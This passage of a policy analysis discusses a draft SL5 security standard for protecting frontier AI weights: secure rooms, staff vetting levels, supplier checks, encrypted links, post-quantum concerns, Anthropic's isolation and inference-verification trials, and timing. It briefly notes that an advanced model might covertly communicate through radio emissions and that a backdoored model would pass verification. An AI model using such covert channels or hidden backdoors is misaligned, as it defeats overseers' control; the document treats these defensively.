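The draft bases its building rules on those for the rooms where the US government handles intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous, sound-insulated barrier, with no windows wherever safety codes allow. People must enter through two interlocking doors. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls.

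Computers give off faint radio signals that may reveal what they are processing, so the racks holding protected models need their own shielding. It has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion. The draft also mentions that an advanced model might use such signals to communicate covertly.

Every desk connected to the network has to be in one of these rooms. A developer could put some of the rooms in San Francisco and link them to a data centre in the desert, so its engineers wouldn't have to move there. But they couldn't work from home or bring a phone to their desks.

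A rule about escorts may be even more burdensome. Only staff in the highest vetting tier may enter without an escort, and two of them must always be present. That tier is for the custodians of the weights, but a research floor may hold hundreds of people. Read literally, the rule would force a developer either to give most of its researchers the highest clearance, which would make the top tier much less selective, or to have its custodians spend their days escorting colleagues.

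The company's own security chief or a site manager would certify that a building meets the standard. The task force lists as an open question whether this gives real assurance compared with government accreditation.

### Vetting staff and suppliers

The draft sorts all jobs into five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), with stricter checks and duties at each step.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | Main duties |
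|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | More frequent checks | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Two-party authorisation, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Interviews, intensive monitoring of work in compartments | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

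The company repeats its screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Any operation on the weights that requires two people must include at least one custodian. These measures address the sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover. They also slow hiring, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring. The task force has not settled how to screen people from other countries to an equivalent standard.

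Suppliers need checks as well, because a chip altered in the factory could bypass every other protection. The draft requires an inventory of suppliers ranked by importance, physical inspection of critical parts, tests for counterfeits, and contracts that pass the same duties on to subcontractors. Before accepting accelerators, the developer tests a sample to confirm that their security features work.

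All this slows purchasing while accelerators are scarce. The draft also recommends using several suppliers where possible, but few companies make chips suitable for frontier training. Thiergart has said there is no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so other controls have to make up for parts a developer can't fully trust.

### Links between sites

A developer may spread its SL5 network over several buildings. Traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. If an attacker finds a flaw in one, the other should still protect the data. The cables carrying an enclave's traffic out of a secure zone must also run through hardened pipes with alarms, even though the traffic is encrypted.

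Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly to each other. If a transfer is too large for the outgoing limit, staff have to carry it on encrypted disks. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because machines exchange adjustments to the weights throughout training, and a full set of adjustments is roughly as large as the weights. If each training step takes ten seconds, machines would normally make 8,640 exchanges a day, and one daily courier delivery would have to replace them.

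The task force offers one speculative way around this, in which sites do reinforcement learning separately and combine their results daily. This is more plausible than splitting the main training run because reinforcement learning involves many independent practice attempts. Nobody has shown that it works at frontier scale under these rules.

Training at a single huge site is simpler, but it requires an enormous power supply, and one drone strike or cooling failure could stop the whole run.

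### The NSA's warning on encryption

The draft already expressed doubt about whether anyone could secure long-distance links against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. On 2 December, the NSA (2026) added a new reason for doubt when it told operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods designed to resist future quantum computers.

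This was partly because of discoveries that AI companies had reported to the government, but the NSA did not say that anyone had broken current encryption in practice. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had done so, but still advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that Anthropic had just disclosed research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic said its method did not break the standards in practice, though it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Moving to them still makes sense, because a powerful enough quantum computer would defeat the older methods. But an organisation should also be able to replace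 the new standards later.

The discoveries show a limit of the two-device rule for links between AI data centres. Using different suppliers protects against a mistake in one company's product, but if both devices rely on the same mathematical standard, a flaw in that standard affects both. The draft sets a level of testing for the devices but leaves the choice of algorithms largely to other rules, so a developer would itself have to require different algorithms.

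The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A model's weights may be outdated by then, but records of unpublished research could still be useful. This makes the rule that large transfers travel on disks look more sensible, because nobody can record a disk's contents by tapping a cable, though the disks still need guarding in transit.

The accelerators pose a harder problem. Under the draft, a chip accepts only firmware (its built-in control software) that the manufacturer has signed, and it checks the signature with keys fixed in the hardware. The NSA cautions that such keys and the signature methods that use them may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. If the signature method were later broken, an attacker might be able to install firmware that switched off the chip's other protections. A developer ordering chips for 2028 therefore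 has to ask for replaceable signature methods now.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has tried out parts of this approach. In February 2026 it set a goal of starting "moonshot" security projects, and by April it had chosen two, according to its *Previous goals*. One was a small-scale imitation of its research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical controls. The other was a way to prove which weights had produced a given answer.

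In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first stage of the isolation project from 15 May to 30 September so staff could work on more ordinary improvements. After early discussions, it was "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

By the end of September, Anthropic had built prototype environments and run real kinds of work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had also studied which systems would take longest to adapt for air-gapped work and listed the controls it would need. In October, it reported that it had begun using those controls and planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

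With that plan, Anthropic hasn't withdrawn the doubt it expressed in May. A machine that answers requests needs only a narrow connection, while researchers need to bring in data, change code and compare results all day. Anthropic also left most of the physical security out of its trials to spend the effort on other work. Construction and entry rules are among the slowest and most disruptive parts of the SL5 draft, so the trials probably underestimate the total delay and disruption. Anthropic's public update gives no figure for lost productivity, which is what other developers would most want to know.

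The second project produced a prototype that runs on Anthropic's live service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. The company worries that a sophisticated attacker might alter a model after training to sabotage research or make the model serve the attacker's aims. While building the prototype, Anthropic began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, the text passing between its systems. The signatures have already revealed one very rare, harmless error.

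This check, which Anthropic calls inference verification, can show that nobody has swapped the model, but not that the original was sound. A model backdoored during training would pass every check. The check also doesn't prevent theft, since a thief can copy weights without changing them.

Anthropic's broadest security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements that protect its weights and training from attackers by 1 July 2027. In October it added physical security at data centres and the security of the underlying machines, because it is building more of its own sites. "A strong majority" is an odd target, because the company could finish nine-tenths of the list and still leave open the gap that an attacker would use. The company itself observes in the same document that security depends on the weakest link.

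A related goal, due on 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. This could narrow the logging gaps that delayed Anthropic's discovery of several earlier incidents.

### The timing problem

The main difficulty is that the models may be ready before the defences.

| Date | Expected event | Source of the date |
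|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | AI could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams | Anthropic, as a plausible earliest date |
| 1 July 2027 | Most of the listed security improvements are in place | Anthropic's target |
| By 2028 | Automated AI researchers | OpenAI's expectation in October 2025 |
| 2028 or 2029 | Developers are able to adopt SL5 | The task force's target |

If these dates are right, a developer could have the kind of model SL5 is meant for at least a year before it has SL5. Anthropic's July 2027 target falls after its earliest date for automated research, and is not on its list of the main things it expects to have finished by then. All the dates are uncertain, and companies' forecasts about their own models may be too early. But construction and chip projects often run late, so the gap could just as easily grow.

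The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the default path, SL5 will probably not arrive before automated AI research. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the effort was "probably about three years late". According to MATS, a research training programme, the team has since moved from writing requirements to prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. The prototypes should shorten later work, but full-size buildings will still be needed.

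The promised six-month switch to SL5 is possible only if the buildings, chips and vetted staff are already in place. A developer that lacks them and decides to switch in early 2027 can't do so by that summer.

A developer could still do part of the work early. OpenAI already trains its frontier models without live internet access. This is much weaker isolation than an air gap, but it shows that a company can impose some isolation within months. A developer could also put one especially dangerous model on a small isolated network with a few dozen staff. That model would then contribute much less to research, and research may be why the company built it.

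The remaining option is to delay the models until the defences are strong enough. Anthropic has promised to do this only where it is clearly ahead of its competitors, so the commitment does not apply in a close race, when a state has most reason to steal a model.

### Whether any company can withstand a state

Some security practitioners think SL5 is out of reach. They argue that nobody can protect a file in constant use for two years against one of a major state's highest-priority operations. They say the proposed measures omit some ordinary spying techniques, and that companies would never accept the isolation and supply-chain rules that real protection requires. On this view, the only sure way to prevent the theft is not to create the model.

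Supporters of SL5 promise less than the critics assume. RAND's cautious wording allows for some successful thefts, and Thiergart hopes, more modestly, to make attacks require far more resources. That would help even if some attacks succeeded, because a model that takes a state three years to copy is old by the time the state has it, and devoting 1,000 experts to one company leaves fewer for the others. The critics' point about companies refusing the rules is harder to answer, and Anthropic's scepticism in May supports it.

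Deterrence could also help protect weights. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as more important than any technical measure. The threat of retaliation could discourage an attack that technical defences would not stop. But it works only if the victim notices the theft and can identify the thief, and a state that copies weights quietly may never be detected or identified. Deterrence is probably better suited to sabotage, which tends to have visible effects.

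### Vetting, money and the government's part

The draft describes its vetting as the closest a private company can get to government clearance, but expresses doubt that this is enough. A company can interview referees and search public records, but it can't check intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a foreign agent. The task force suggests that developers might need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

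Using the existing clearance system as it is would cause other problems. Thiergart considers it too slow for the industry, which depends heavily on engineers who aren't US citizens, and thinks the compartments typical of secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. Gekker and colleagues also favour vetting adapted to AI work. The most practical arrangement may be for a company to choose whom to hire while an agency checks the few people who would handle weights. This would still require legal authority and a way for rejected employees to appeal.

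There is wider agreement that the government should help than on what it should pay for. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat frontier developers' security as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in measures that no single company can justify commercially. Nevo's proposed national programme would cover hardware, software, staff and buildings.

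Thiergart also suggests rewarding companies that reach a given security level, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules, and having intelligence agencies test companies' defences. Rewards could speed up construction, but exemptions would have to depend on an inspection, or companies would have a reason to overstate their level.

The case for public money is strongest for things that every developer could use but none has enough reason to fund alone, such as a tamper-proof device for weights or research on detecting poisoned data. It is much weaker for a company's own fences, guards and custodians, because these protect assets from which the company earns billions, and paying for them would give it an advantage over competitors. Governments could also help without new funding. The NSA approves encryption devices to a higher standard than the draft requires, but AI developers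 can't get them unless the rules change, because they are available only to the government and its contractors.
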